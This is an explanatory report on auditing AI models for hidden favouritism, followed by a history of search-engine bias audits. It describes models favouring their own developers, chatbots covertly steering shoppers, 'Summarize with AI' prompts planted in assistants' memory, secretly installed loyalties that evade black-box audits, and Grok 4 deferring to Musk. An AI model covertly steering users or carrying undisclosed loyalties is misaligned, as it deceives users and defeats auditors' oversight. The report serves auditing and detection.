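# Auditing a language model for favouritism when the beneficiary is unknown

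## What does it mean for a model to favour someone nobody suspects?

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others sell assistants built on such models, and people ask these assistants which insurance to buy, which job to take and whom to support in a war. The answers help somebody. Auditing a model for favouritism means checking whether they systematically help the same company, person or state. This is much harder when the auditor doesn't know which one to check.

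In this report, an entity is anything with a proper name that can gain or lose from an answer. All its spellings and product names count as the same entity. The baseline is the treatment an entity would get from an even-handed model. Auditors have to define it themselves, which is harder than it sounds. A tilt is a systematic departure from that baseline. The beneficiary is the entity that gains from a tilt, whether or not anyone created the tilt on purpose.

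Suppose a shopper asks an assistant which running shoes to buy, and five brands make equally good ones. An even-handed assistant would put each brand first about 20% of the time, while one that favours a particular brand might put it first 25% of the time. The shopper sees only one answer, which recommends a decent shoe, so nothing looks wrong. Someone who asked ten times would see the favoured brand first 2.5 times on average instead of twice, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Over a million such conversations, though, the brand gets about 50,000 extra recommendations. An auditor who already suspects the brand can detect this with about a thousand answers, because at that sample size chance typically moves a 20% share by only about 1.3 percentage points. An auditor who suspects nobody has to check every shoe brand, and by chance some will look favoured when they aren't.

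Most real shoppers miss much cruder steering than this. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular eBook readers choose a book from a Kindle catalogue after secretly marking a random fifth of the titles as sponsored. With an ordinary search page that listed sponsored titles near the top, 22.4% chose one. With a chatbot told to push those titles, 61.2% did, and only 22.3% of the people using it reported noticing any bias. When the researchers also told the chatbot to hide its intent, 40.7% chose a sponsored title, about double the 20% expected by chance, and 14.6% reported noticing bias.

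### How a tilt arises

The most ordinary cause of favouritism is fame. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that models recall names in proportion to how often they appear in training text, and recall obscure ones poorly. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, put Italian shopping questions to three commercial assistants and collected 19,200 answers. Brands in the top fifth by popularity, measured by Google searches, appeared 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average of 1,176 brands. Letting the assistants search the web did not correct this.

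Famous brands may be better, so Monaco and colleagues tested the name separately from the product. They gave four models five product pages to rank and changed the names on one page while keeping its facts. The page ranked lower under an invented brand than under its real one. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) reports near-total dominance by known brands when products are otherwise identical, but the dominance disappeared once the products differed in quality. The two findings are consistent if real product pages seldom make it obvious which product is better, so that the name often breaks the tie.

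The developer's commercial interest can bias a model too. A developer can sell placement, and Salvi and colleagues note that major companies are already experimenting with sponsored content in chat. But a model can also favour its developer without any advertiser being involved. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely the "AI bubble" was to pop within five years, using prompts in which the user mentioned in passing that they might invest in a particular AI company. Anthropic's Claude models gave lower probabilities when that company was Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT was neutral, and Google's Gemini leaned slightly against Google.

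The investment might make the company relevant to the question, so Betley and colleagues ran a second test in which a company's name appeared only as a tag on a tweet, and the user asked whether *any* company would reach human-level AI through language models. Two Claude models still leaned toward Anthropic. In a third test, the user asked only for research papers that might help in choosing between two jobs. Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on how employees can reshape dull roles in 50% of answers when the duller job was at Anthropic, and in 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. The researchers developed most of these tests on Claude models first, so the results do not rank the developers fairly. The tests also measure only behaviour, so they cannot show whether anyone at Anthropic wanted it.

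Outsiders can bias a model in their own favour. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, published an article on his personal website naming himself the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Within 24 hours ChatGPT and Google were repeating the claim, as he recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Companies do the same for profit. Microsoft (2026) described "Summarize with AI" buttons that open the visitor's own assistant with a ready-made prompt, which tells it to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days its security researchers found 50 such prompts from 31 companies, all of them real businesses. The technique works better on some assistants than others. When it works, the instruction is stored in one user's saved memory, so an auditor who queries the same assistant from a fresh account won't detect it. Text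 that outsiders plant on the web can also end up in a later model's training data, where the bias it creates affects every user.

### Secret loyalties

The remaining cause is that someone installed the favouritism deliberately. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues, 2026) says that a model has a secret loyalty when somebody has intentionally caused it to advance a specific actor's interests and has not disclosed this to operators, auditors or users. The paper calls that actor the principal (here, the beneficiary) and gives as examples a hostile state and an executive at an AI company.

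The definition excludes a tilt that comes from fame, because nobody intended it. It also excludes a preference that a developer writes into the published rules for its model, because that preference isn't secret. Kwon and colleagues think governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with preferences that are published.

Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises two dimensions for sorting secret loyalties. Activation breadth is the range of situations that set the loyalty off, from a particular trigger, such as a password, to every conversation, which the model assesses for a chance to help the beneficiary. Action space breadth is the range of things the model does once the loyalty is active, from one fixed output to whatever it judges most useful in context.

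In the shoe example, a model with a narrow loyalty might recommend one brand whenever the prompt contains a certain phrase, and show no favouritism otherwise. An auditor who never typed that phrase could read a million answers without seeing the loyalty. A model with a broad loyalty might recommend the brand to one user, play down a rival's safety recall for another and list the brand's products first when writing software for a retailer. A broad loyalty is active far more often, but no single test connects these behaviours. Fixed responses to narrow triggers are easier to build. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained small models with narrow loyalties, and auditors who could only ask questions detected little unless they already knew the principal.

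### Grok 4 and Elon Musk

The best-known case of a deployed model deferring to one person was discovered without a formal audit. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released its chatbot Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Grok 4 displays its searches as it works, and within two days users noticed that some of them were for Musk's opinions.

The data scientist Jeremy Howard asked Grok whom it supported in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and demanded a one-word answer. Gizmodo reported that Grok displayed the caption "Considering Elon Musk's views" and then answered "Israel". Of the 64 sources Grok cited, 54 concerned Musk, according to *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (MacRumors, 2025). The same article reports that TechCrunch reproduced the behaviour on several other controversial topics. AFP also saw it with a question about colonising Mars (*Latest Grok chatbot turns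 to Musk for some answers*, 2025). Howard found that less sensitive subjects did not trigger the behaviour.

The independent researcher Simon Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced the behaviour on his first attempt and then got the chatbot to print its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation. The prompt told Grok to look for sources representing all sides of controversial questions. It did not mention Musk, which counts against the obvious explanation that xAI had told Grok to behave this way. When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", as another user had suggested, Grok gave a long comparison of the two sides instead of a one-word verdict. He guessed that Grok had the information that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, and so searched for Musk's view when asked for its own.

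xAI's explanation was much the same. By 13 July it had added a note to the system prompt saying that taking opinions from its developers' public statements was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI", and that a fix to the model itself was in the works, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025). Two days later the company issued a statement, which Willison reprinted. Asked "What do you think?", it said, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinion but, knowing it was Grok 4 by xAI, searched for what xAI or Musk had said "to align itself with the company". A new line in the prompt told Grok to rely on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

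*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) makes this account plausible. It reports that models preferred the company associated with whichever identity the researchers had just assigned them. When told they were a fictional model called Kingo, they preferred the fictional company that had supposedly trained it. A model can apparently come to favour its owner just from information about who the owner is. If that happened with Grok 4, there was no secret loyalty, because nobody intended one, but the model still favoured Musk by giving his opinions weight that it did not give other people's.

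Nobody needed a list of suspects to find this favouritism, because Musk's name appeared in plain text in the search trace even though the users' questions had not mentioned him. Anyone who did have a list would have checked his name first. The answer itself was a single word, and in another user's session, where Grok searched for its own past statements instead, the word was "Palestine". An auditor reading only the answers would have seen an unstable opinion and no beneficiary.

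### Three ways to have no list

A less obvious beneficiary may still appear in a register of companies, listed securities, politicians or states, and the auditor can test every entry. This is expensive and produces false alarms. At the conventional 5% threshold, testing 1,176 brands would flag about 59 even if the model favoured none of them. For secret loyalties the register might be fairly short. Only a limited number of governments, executives and engineers could gain access to the training of a leading model, perhaps a couple of thousand people at most, and an auditor could test them all. This assumes that whoever installs a loyalty does so to benefit themselves or another name on the list. Testing the list would not help with favouritism that comes from fame or from web pages.

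Some beneficiaries, such as private people and very small or new firms, are not in any database an auditor would think to use. A beneficiary may even be invented. Scientific American reports that for his second prank, Germain wrote about made-up traffic police officers with a talent for hula-hooping, and Google's AI summary presented them as real when his interviewer searched for the subject during their conversation. No list an auditor drew up beforehand would have included them, so the auditor has to find such names in the model's answers.

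A model can also favour a class, such as all firms from one state. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) found that Gemini and GPT models over-recommended American entities, with odds ratios near or above 7 to 1. If a foreign entity had a 10% chance of a recommendation, an odds ratio of 7 would give an American one about 44%. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, also over-recommended American entities, but to a lesser degree. Chinese models favoured Chinese brands in *Cultural Encoding in Large Language Models* (2026), which used 1,909 questions in English. Chinese brands came up in 96.8% of the relevant answers from Chinese models and in 31.2% of those from international models. Part of that gap arose because the Chinese models mentioned more brands of every kind, but the difference for Western brands was only 9.2 points.

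A model can favour a group of firms by too little to detect in any one of them. If it favours each of 300 firms by one percentage point, the effect on a single firm will not stand out in a thousand answers, but the average over all 300 will. The auditor has to think of the right grouping before taking that average, and firms can be grouped by country, owner, industry, political leaning and much else.

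### What the auditor has to work with

Most outside auditors have black-box access: they can send prompts and read answers. Sometimes they also get a reasoning trace, like the one that exposed Grok 4, but traces are unreliable. In the test with the tagged tweet, Betley and colleagues found that Claude's reasoning mostly didn't mention any bias, and for closed models they could generally see only summaries of the reasoning. The bias may also come from a system prompt, a user's saved memory or a search result rather than the model itself, so auditors need to know what the model receives besides their prompts.

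Some providers also return token probabilities. A token is a word or part of a word, and the model computes a probability for every candidate token before choosing one. In the shoe example, an auditor could in principle read the 25% and 20% figures from one prompt instead of sampling a thousand answers, and could also see brands too unlikely to appear in the sample. This works less well when a name spans several tokens, or when the model reasons at length before answering, because each run of reasoning changes the probabilities.

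White-box access also gives auditors the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and lets them observe its internal activity as it processes a name. They can then look for an entity that the model handles differently from similar entities, and can run as many tests as their resources allow without the provider seeing them. They may still struggle to distinguish a loyalty from ordinary knowledge about a famous company.

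A developer can give an auditor access to a model's training data without giving access to its weights, or the reverse. Training data can show where favouritism came from, but a commercial model's training text runs to trillions of words, and searching it for a beneficiary's name requires already having a name in mind. The developers of the leading commercial models release neither their weights nor their training data.

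## What would an even-handed model say?

An auditor measures favouritism by comparing how often a model recommends an entity with how often an even-handed model would:

tilt = observed rate − reference rate

The observed rate comes from sampling the model's answers. The reference rate is the baseline as a number, and the auditor has to decide where to get it.

Suppose ten companies make coffee machines, and a model recommends Brand A in 60% of its answers. Brand A has 20% of sales, gets 58% of recommendations from other models and wins 55% of expert tests. The model's tilt towards Brand A is 40 percentage points measured against sales, 5 against the tests and 2 against other models. If the auditor thinks all ten brands deserve equal treatment, the reference rate is 10% and the tilt is 50 points. A rival could cite the 50-point tilt and the developer the 2-point tilt, both with correct arithmetic.

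### Where the reference rate can come from

Expecting every brand to get an equal share makes sense when the products are interchangeable, like the running shoes in the earlier example. When some products are better than others, this baseline counts good advice as favouritism, because a model that steers people away from the worst machine will show a tilt against it. It also misses favouritism that raises a bad machine from no recommendations to 10%, since that is an equal share among ten brands. The baseline also depends on how the auditor counts brands. If the auditor counts Brand A's budget line as an eleventh brand, every brand's equal share drops to 9.1%.

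Using sales or another measure of popularity as the baseline assumes that past buyers chose well and that today's user wants what they wanted. Suppose Brand A has 20% of sales and pays the developer to raise its share of recommendations from 12% to 20%. The two shares now match, so an auditor who adjusts for popularity will miss the paid boost.

Experts know more than the average buyer, but their choices depend on more than quality. A doctor's prescriptions partly reflect what insurers will pay for and what drug companies promote. If the experts and the model share a prejudice, comparing them won't reveal it.

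Measured quality is closer to what a user cares about, and auditors of online platforms have devised statistical tests of merit. But it isn't obvious how to turn test results into a reference rate. Brand A might win 55% of tests because it makes better espresso while its rivals make better filter coffee. A good adviser would then recommend it to the 55% or so of users who want espresso. Or it might win 55% because it is slightly better for everyone and the judges can barely taste the difference. A good adviser would then recommend it to every user, and an auditor using 55% as the reference rate would record a 45-point tilt in a model that did nothing wrong. Tests are also expensive, so auditors seldom have many. With 40 tests, chance typically moves a 55% win rate by about 8 points, which is more than the 5-point tilt in the example.

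Comparing the model with others takes little effort and works for any name that turns up, but it assumes that the other models don't share its bias. If they all learned from similar text and all over-recommend the same famous brand, each will look even-handed compared with the rest.

An auditor without a suspect needs a reference rate for every entity that might be the beneficiary. Private people have no sales figures, and nobody runs expert tests on most small firms. Even using an equal share as the reference rate requires a list of competitors. Only other models can supply a rate for a name the auditor never thought of, though comparing against them misses some tilts.

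The auditor should look at ratios as well as differences. If an obscure firm's share of recommendations rises from 0.1% to 1%, the tilt is only 0.9 percentage points, but the firm gets ten times the customers.

### Five models choose a drug

*Large Language Models Show Product Name Convergence in Drug Recommendations*, published by Sato, Ueda and colleagues in *Nature Health* in October 2026, shows what several of these references give with real products. According to Wanjek (2026), in *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots*, the researchers wrote more than 177,000 fictional patient scenarios covering 123 combinations of disease and drug, with patients of varied backgrounds and incomes. Each scenario specified the disease and the active ingredient, so the model only had to choose whose version of the drug to recommend. US regulators had approved an average of 5.5 versions.

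The researchers gave the scenarios to five models (OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Meta's Llama 4, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash and MedGemma, a medical model) and collected about 880,000 answers. JST, the Japanese research funder that supported the work, reports in *AIモデルによる薬剤推奨は特定製品に集中* (2026) that one product took an average of 97.5% of the first choices for a given disease and ingredient. With 5.5 products, an equal share would be about 18%, so the favoured product had a tilt of roughly 79 points. The models also largely agreed on which product to favour, so an auditor who compared any one of them with the other four would have found little wrong.

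The models mostly favoured brand-name drugs that rank high in Google searches and have their own Wikipedia pages. Only 29.7% of answers matched real prescriptions, according to 24 Канал's *Будьте осторожны с советами чат-ботов*, a Ukrainian news report on the study. Pace (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale e farmaci, i chatbot consigliano quelli più costosi*, reports that the models tended to pass over both recently approved products and the most frequently prescribed ones. They also recommended some products that are no longer on sale, which is a mistake by any standard.

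The researchers then simulated the cost of following the models' advice. Replacing the real mix of products with the recommended ones would have added $55.6 million a year to what pharmacies pay for the prescriptions in the analysis. Wanjek puts this increase at roughly eleven times the original total, which implies an original bill of around $5 million. Pace gives the increase as just over 1%. Both may come from the same number, a rise of "1,0-something per cent", because Italian uses the comma as a decimal mark and an Italian reader could take this as a little over 1%. The larger figure is plausible when brand-name drugs replace cheap generics. Telling the models to prioritise cheaper or generic products shifted their choices somewhat, but they still concentrated on a few products.

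Real prescribing is an imperfect reference. American pharmacists often dispense a generic when the doctor has written a brand name, so the products patients receive reflect pharmacy and insurance rules as well as medical judgement. A model that names the brand may be copying how doctors talk. The higher price is harder to excuse, because the patient would get the same active ingredient.

The study found that models favour visible drugs, but this doesn't prove that visibility causes the preference. An experiment with advertising gives stronger evidence of causation. Shryock (2026) reports in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* that when twelve models answered 33 cases written by physicians, a clearly labelled advertisement raised the share of answers choosing the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. The advertisement described the drug without asking the model to recommend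 it, according to *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026), a French summary of the experiment. The effect exceeded 20 percentage points for all three Gemini models and ranged from 3 to 18 points for OpenAI's, while the three most advanced Claude models showed no clear effect.

In this experiment, the reference rate is how often the same model chooses each drug without the advertisement, so nobody has to decide how often each drug should be chosen. Medical guidelines would have been a much worse reference, because the advertisement moved models between acceptable drugs and did not get them to recommend unsuitable treatments. An auditor checking each answer against the guidelines would have found nothing to report.

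### Questions with a known neutral answer

Auditors can sometimes avoid choosing a reference by asking about something that didn't happen. Choi, Choi and Jang (2026) did this in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, using records from the UN Security Council, where China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto a resolution. The researchers took about 650 resolutions that had passed, so none of the five had voted against them. They told the model to suppose that one of the five had vetoed the resolution and asked which was most likely to have done so.

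The test was run three times on each of four models, all small or fairly old by late 2026. The table gives each country's share of the accusations, calculated from the average counts.

| Country accused | Mistral Small | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 30B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 89% | 68% | 54% | 37% |
| United States | 3% | 11% | 32% | 60% |
| China | 5% | 18% | 12% | 2% |
| France | 2% | 2% | 2% | 1% |
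| United Kingdom | 0% | 0% | under 1% | under 1% |

Choi and colleagues treat every accusation as a sign of bias against the accused country, because the true number of vetoes is zero. This seems too strong, because the model is told in the question that somebody cast a veto, and a diplomat who had to guess would think of the countries that veto most. Russia and the United States have cast most of the vetoes of recent decades, while Britain and France have hardly used theirs since the 1980s. "Nobody" is the neutral answer to who vetoed the resolution, but the model had to say who would have done so.

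The differences between the models are better evidence. All of them had to guess about the same countries and resolutions, yet Mistral Small named the United States 3% of the time and GPT-4o mini 60%, so at least one of them is far from the right figure, whatever that is. An auditor could also make the test cleaner by asking who vetoed the resolution and accepting "none of them" as an answer. Naming any country would then be an error, and the auditor could check whether the errors mostly name one country.

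Another test in the benchmark has firmer answers because it compares the models' votes with real ones. The models voted as each country's representative on 66 draft resolutions that had failed. A model scored +1 for supporting a resolution the country had opposed, −1 for opposing one the country had supported, and +0.5 or −0.5 for a mistake involving an abstention. All four models voted more favourably than France, the United Kingdom and the United States had, with totals between +13 and +25. GPT-4o mini scored −30 for both China and Russia, while the other three models scored between −5 and +9.

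Even with a factual record, an unbiased model wouldn't always score zero. If a country voted against every draft, any mistake the model made about its votes would make it look more supportive. A model that guessed at random would therefore appear to favour that country.

For questions of opinion, such as which of two countries is more "uncooperative", Choi and colleagues had to construct an answer by scoring votes on the failed drafts. A vote in favour earned half a point, an abstention nothing and a vote against minus one. They adjusted the scores for how often each country had sponsored drafts on that kind of issue, and used a language model to classify each draft by which of the Council's functions it concerned. On maintaining peace and security, China came first, the United States fourth and Russia last. Measured against rankings like this one, all four models were biased against China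 on six of the Council's eight functions. An auditor who thinks abstaining is uncooperative could score the same votes differently and might find less bias.

### Is it biased to favour famous brands?

Choi and colleagues distinguish two meanings of bias. A model can be biased relative to the world as it is or relative to the world as it ought to be. They use the first meaning for countries, because countries behave differently and a model that treated them alike would be unrealistic. For brands, people disagree about which meaning should apply.

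The best argument for letting a model favour famous brands is that reputation is evidence about things a shopper can't check. A company that has sold millions of kettles has a lot to lose from a dangerous one, and if its kettles often failed, there would be many complaints online. An unknown company may make a better kettle, or it may be a month-old website selling fakes. Human advisers rely on reputation for this reason, and a model that ignored it would sometimes give worse advice. *Incumbent Advantage* fits this view, since known brands dominated only among identical products. A sensible shopper does roughly the same, using a name to break a tie and setting it aside when there is better information.

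The best argument against favouring known brands is that companies can buy fame. The advertising experiment shows that paid visibility can change a model's choice without adding any information about the patient. Relying on reputation is even harder to defend in the drug study, where the rival products had the same active ingredient and regulators had approved them all. A famous name is little evidence of quality there, yet the models still chose it at a much higher price. This preference may also reinforce itself. Recommendations bring sales, sales bring reviews and articles, and later models learn from them, so a good newcomer gets few chances to earn a reputation. A shop assistant with this habit affects only a few customers, but when five leading models share it, a newcomer may have no other way to reach customers.

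Much of the disagreement is about whether a brand's name still predicts quality once the model knows everything else about the product. Auditors could test this by taking products with similar specifications and prices and checking whether the famous ones do better in independent tests. If they do, the size of that advantage suggests how much favouritism is reasonable. The answer probably varies by market. Reputation should matter a lot when choosing a builder or an insurer, whose work is hard to judge in advance, and very little when choosing between generic versions of a pill. This test would not settle whether newcomers deserve some extra exposure so that they can build a reputation.

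An auditor searching for an unknown beneficiary can make some progress without settling what an even-handed model would say. Adjusting for popularity shortens the list of candidates by removing names whose favourable treatment can be explained by fame. But it also makes a secret loyalty to an already famous company much harder to detect.

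## How did auditors of search engines and recommenders detect favouritism?

American Airlines used its reservation system, SABRE, to steer customers towards its own flights. It launched SABRE in 1960, and by the mid-1970s travel agents across the United States were using the system's terminals to book flights on most airlines. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) describes how American's staff noticed that agents tended to choose the first flight on the screen, even when another suited the customer better. The staff then found that they could favour American without mentioning it in the ranking rules, by ranking flights on features its own flights happened to have, such as nonstop service or particular connecting airports.

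Over time the manipulation became cruder. The first flight listed was often an American Airlines flight that was much longer and more expensive than the alternatives, and travel agents and rival airlines noticed. American's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that displaying its own flights first was "the competitive raison d'etre" for creating its reservation system. In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated US airlines, banned reservation systems from ranking flights by airline. It also made them disclose their ranking criteria and the weight of each to anyone who asked, so rivals could look for criteria chosen to suit the owner.

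Travel agents could detect American Airlines' favouritism on the SABRE booking system without statistics. Nearly every traveller prefers a shorter and cheaper flight, so an agent could see that a better one was further down the screen, and everyone knew that American owned SABRE. It is much harder to say which web page, song or kettle should come first.

### Five ways to audit a platform

Sandvig and colleagues asked how outsiders could check systems like Google's and YouTube's. They started from an older kind of audit, in which researchers send employers equivalent résumés under names such as Emily and Lakisha and count the replies. Because the researchers assign the names at random, a consistent difference in replies must come from the name. Sandvig and colleagues adapted this method to online platforms and described five audit designs.

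In a code audit, the auditor reads the algorithm itself. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that this would reveal much, because large systems are complicated and their behaviour depends on the data they process. Reddit had published most of its ranking code, and expert programmers still disagreed about what it did. They also point out that no company's code will contain an explicit instruction to discriminate illegally. In 2023, though, Twitter published much of its recommendation code, and readers found a label called "author_is_elon" for posts by its owner, Elon Musk, beside labels for Democrats and Republicans. Twitter's engineers said the labels were only used to measure how changes to the system affected different groups, and the company removed them. Reading the code had identified a possible beneficiary, but could not show whether the engineers' explanation was true.

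An auditor can also survey users about what they see, or ask them to share their searches and results. This doesn't disturb the platform, but people's memories are unreliable, and two users who get different results usually differ in many ways. In a scraping audit, a program sends many requests and records the responses. A journalist at *The Atlantic* used this method to count the 76,897 film genres that Netflix had generated. Without an experiment, it is hard to tell from scraped data why a platform behaves as it does.

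Auditors can also run experiments with fake accounts, which researchers call sock puppets. They create accounts that differ in one respect, such as apparent income, and compare what each receives. The remaining design replaces the fake accounts with recruited people who carry out the same instructions. Sandvig and colleagues preferred it, partly because US computer-crime law seemed to forbid a program from posing as a user but to allow paying a person to do the same. In 2020, in a case Sandvig helped to bring, a federal court reduced the legal risk of using fake accounts by ruling that breaking a website's terms of service is not a crime under that law. Platforms can still close an auditor's accounts or sue for breach of contract.

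Fake accounts and recruited users work well for finding out which users a platform treats badly, but to find out which companies it favours, an auditor also has to compare the items it displays.

### Do search engines favour their own services?

In August 2010, Benjamin Edelman and Benjamin Lockwood of Harvard searched five search engines for 32 terms describing services that search engines offer, such as "email", "maps" and "calendar". The table shows how often four of the engines put a page belonging to Google, Yahoo or Microsoft first, not counting boxes of images, maps and videos. It omits the fifth, AOL, which used Google's results.

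| Engine searched | Google page first | Yahoo page first | Microsoft page first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 11 of 32 | 1 | 0 |
| Yahoo | 3 | 11 | 0 |
| Bing (Microsoft) | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Ask | 6 | 7 | 0 |

Edelman and Lockwood used the other engines as the baseline rather than trying to decide which page deserved to come first. Google put a Google page first in 11 searches and another page first in 21, which gives odds of 0.52. The other three engines together put a Google page first in 14 of 96 searches, which gives odds of 14 to 82, or 0.17. The ratio of these odds is 3.1, and a gap this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Yahoo's odds ratio for its own pages was 3.3. Google's odds ratio fell to 1.3 over the whole first page of results, which could easily be chance.

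The researchers described the odds ratio of 3.1 as Google linking to its own services more than three times as often as other engines did, and KUNC's *Researchers* (2011) repeated a similar figure. This overstates the difference, because odds ratios exaggerate how much more often something happens when it is fairly common. Google put its own page first in 34% of searches and the other engines did so in 15%, which is 2.4 times as often.

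Edelman and Lockwood used click data to test whether Google ranked Gmail highly because people who search with Google also prefer Gmail. The first result normally received 72% of clicks and the second 13%. But when people searched Google for "email", Gmail came first and received 29%, while Yahoo Mail came second and received 54%. This is good evidence that Gmail was ranked too high for that search, but "email" was the only term for which they found a large and stable reversal on Google.

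A Google spokesman told KUNC that Edelman was a longtime paid consultant for Microsoft and had built a "highly biased test that his sponsor would pass". Edelman did list Microsoft as a client. Google also said the researchers had picked their search terms to get the result they wanted, since "maps" led to Google Maps but "directions" led to its rival Mapquest. To see whether the pattern held more widely, Edelman and Lockwood tried 90 common terms about internet software in *Appendix 3* to their study, and Google and Yahoo again each tended to favour their own pages. Search Engine Land's *Study* drew the opposite conclusion from the main results, because Google usually put somebody else's page first. Both descriptions are accurate, because a company's pages can come first in a minority of searches on its own engine and still come first more often there than on other engines.

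The charge that the test suited Microsoft looks stronger once the boxes are included. In *Appendix 4*, Edelman and Lockwood found that Bing put a box at the top for 37.5% of the terms, compared with 6.3% for Google. With boxes included, Bing's odds ratio for its own services among the top three results was 14.7, while Google's and Yahoo's were each below 2. KUNC's report that Bing was by far the most honest engine held only for ordinary links.

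Another problem with using rivals as a baseline is that they may rank each other's services unfairly. Yahoo had a reason to rank Gmail low, and if it did, Google's normal treatment of Gmail would look generous by comparison. Wright (2011), in *Extending & Rebutting Edelman & Lockwood on Search Bias*, repeated the 32 searches with Blekko, a small independent engine that had no stake in either Google's or Microsoft's services. In 21.9% of searches, Google put its own content first and neither Bing nor Blekko did. In another 21.9%, at least one of them also put Google's content first. Bing put Microsoft content first for five terms. Neither Google nor Blekko did so for any of them, and Blekko did not list that content on its first page. Wright concluded that Bing favoured itself more than Google did, but warned against drawing strong conclusions from 32 hand-picked terms. Agreement with Blekko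 also doesn't prove that a result deserved its rank, since Blekko may have relied on similar signals of popularity.

### What counts as Google's own content?

Google also rejected the idea that its boxes were separate products. Schmidt (2011), in *Response of Eric Schmidt, Executive Chairman, Google Inc*, told a US Senate subcommittee that its maps and shopping results "are our search service", and so could not be "favored" over anything. He added that a page on YouTube, which Google owns, ranked no higher than an identical page on another company's site would. Outsiders could not test this directly, because they could not move a page between owners. The *Wall Street Journal* later approximated that test by searching for the exact titles of videos that were on both YouTube and a competing site. The YouTube copy overwhelmingly came first. But it may also have had more views and links, and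 Google again denied giving YouTube any preference.

The Markup's *How We Analyzed Google's Search Results* (2020) measured space on the results page, which avoided the question of identical pages. The reporters took 15,269 search terms from Google's lists of trending topics and ran them on a simulated iPhone. Their software coloured each part of the results page according to who benefited from it and counted the pixels. Text that Google displayed in its own boxes and links to Google's services counted as Google's. Links to other websites counted as non-Google, with separate categories for advertisements and news pages that Google stored on its servers.

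Google's content filled 62.6% of the first screen, and other websites' content filled 19.2%. In one in five searches, the first screen had no ordinary link to an outside site. Over the whole first page, the shares were much closer, at 41% for Google and 44.8% for other websites, because Google placed most outside links further down.

Google's share of the first screen depended heavily on how the categories were defined, ranging from 48.6% to 83.1% under the other definitions that The Markup tried. Google was the largest category under every definition, so that finding does not depend on one debatable choice. Google objected that trending searches are unrepresentative, that answering a question directly helps the user, and that the reporters had not measured any other search engine. The last objection is the most serious for an audit of favouritism, because it leaves the 62.6% figure without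 a reference rate. If a neutral engine would also fill half the screen with weather forecasts and quick answers, Google's favouritism towards itself is far smaller than 62.6% suggests.

### Slanted sources and slanted rankings

An engine can return slanted results just because the material it searches is slanted. Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Search Bias*, found a way to separate the two on Twitter. They ran 25 searches for US presidential candidates and debates every ten minutes for a week in December 2015, saving the top 20 results each time. They also collected the full stream of tweets containing those search terms, more than 8.2 million in all. Each tweet received a score between −1 for Republican and +1 for Democratic, based on the accounts its author followed. They then calculated:

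input bias = average score of all the matching tweets

output bias = average score of the results shown, with higher results counting for more

ranking bias = output bias − input bias

To give higher results more weight, the auditors took the average score of the top result, the top two, the top three and so on, and then averaged those averages. With only two results, the first would count for three quarters of the final score and the second for one quarter.

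| Search | Input bias | Output bias | Ranking bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.16 |
| Hillary Clinton | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Donald Trump | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Ted Cruz | −0.11 | −0.48 | −0.37 |
| Jeb Bush | 0.09 | −0.31 | −0.40 |

Most of the Democratic slant in Twitter's results for Sanders came from the people tweeting about him, so the results alone would have wrongly suggested that the ranking strongly favoured Democrats. For Bush, the ranking turned a slightly Democratic pool of tweets into clearly Republican results, but this doesn't show that Twitter took a side. When Kulshrestha and colleagues sorted the same tweets by number of retweets, the ranking bias was −0.46, so a rule that promoted popular tweets would have had much the same effect.

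The scores describe the tweets' authors, not what they wrote. The sampled tweets by Democratic-leaning authors in Trump's results mocked or criticised him. A positive ranking bias therefore helped Clinton, whose results came from friendlier authors, and probably hurt Trump.

The subtraction works only if the auditor can obtain every item the engine could have chosen. Twitter offered researchers that stream at the time, but Google never offered an equivalent for the web.

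### How the European Commission proved its case

The European Commission, which could demand Google's data, examined about 1.7 billion real searches while investigating Google's price-comparison service. It announced a €2.42 billion fine in June 2017 (European Commission, *Antitrust*, 2017).

The Commission showed that Google displayed its own comparison service in a box with pictures at or near the top of the page, while rival services appeared as plain links. Google also applied algorithms to rivals, including one called Panda, that could push them down the results, but it did not apply these to its own service. Even the highest-ranked rival appeared on average only on page four. After Google's demotions, traffic to certain rivals suddenly dropped by 85% in Britain, 92% in Germany and 80% in France, and the Commission found no other explanation. It also cited evidence that position itself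 mattered, since moving a first result down to third place cut its clicks by about half.

*Discriminatory Leveraging Plus*, a legal commentary, stresses that the Commission's case against Google rested on Google both promoting its own shopping service and demoting its rivals'. This made the evidence unusually strong, because the Commission could show that Google applied different rules to its own service and didn't have to decide where each shopping site should rank.

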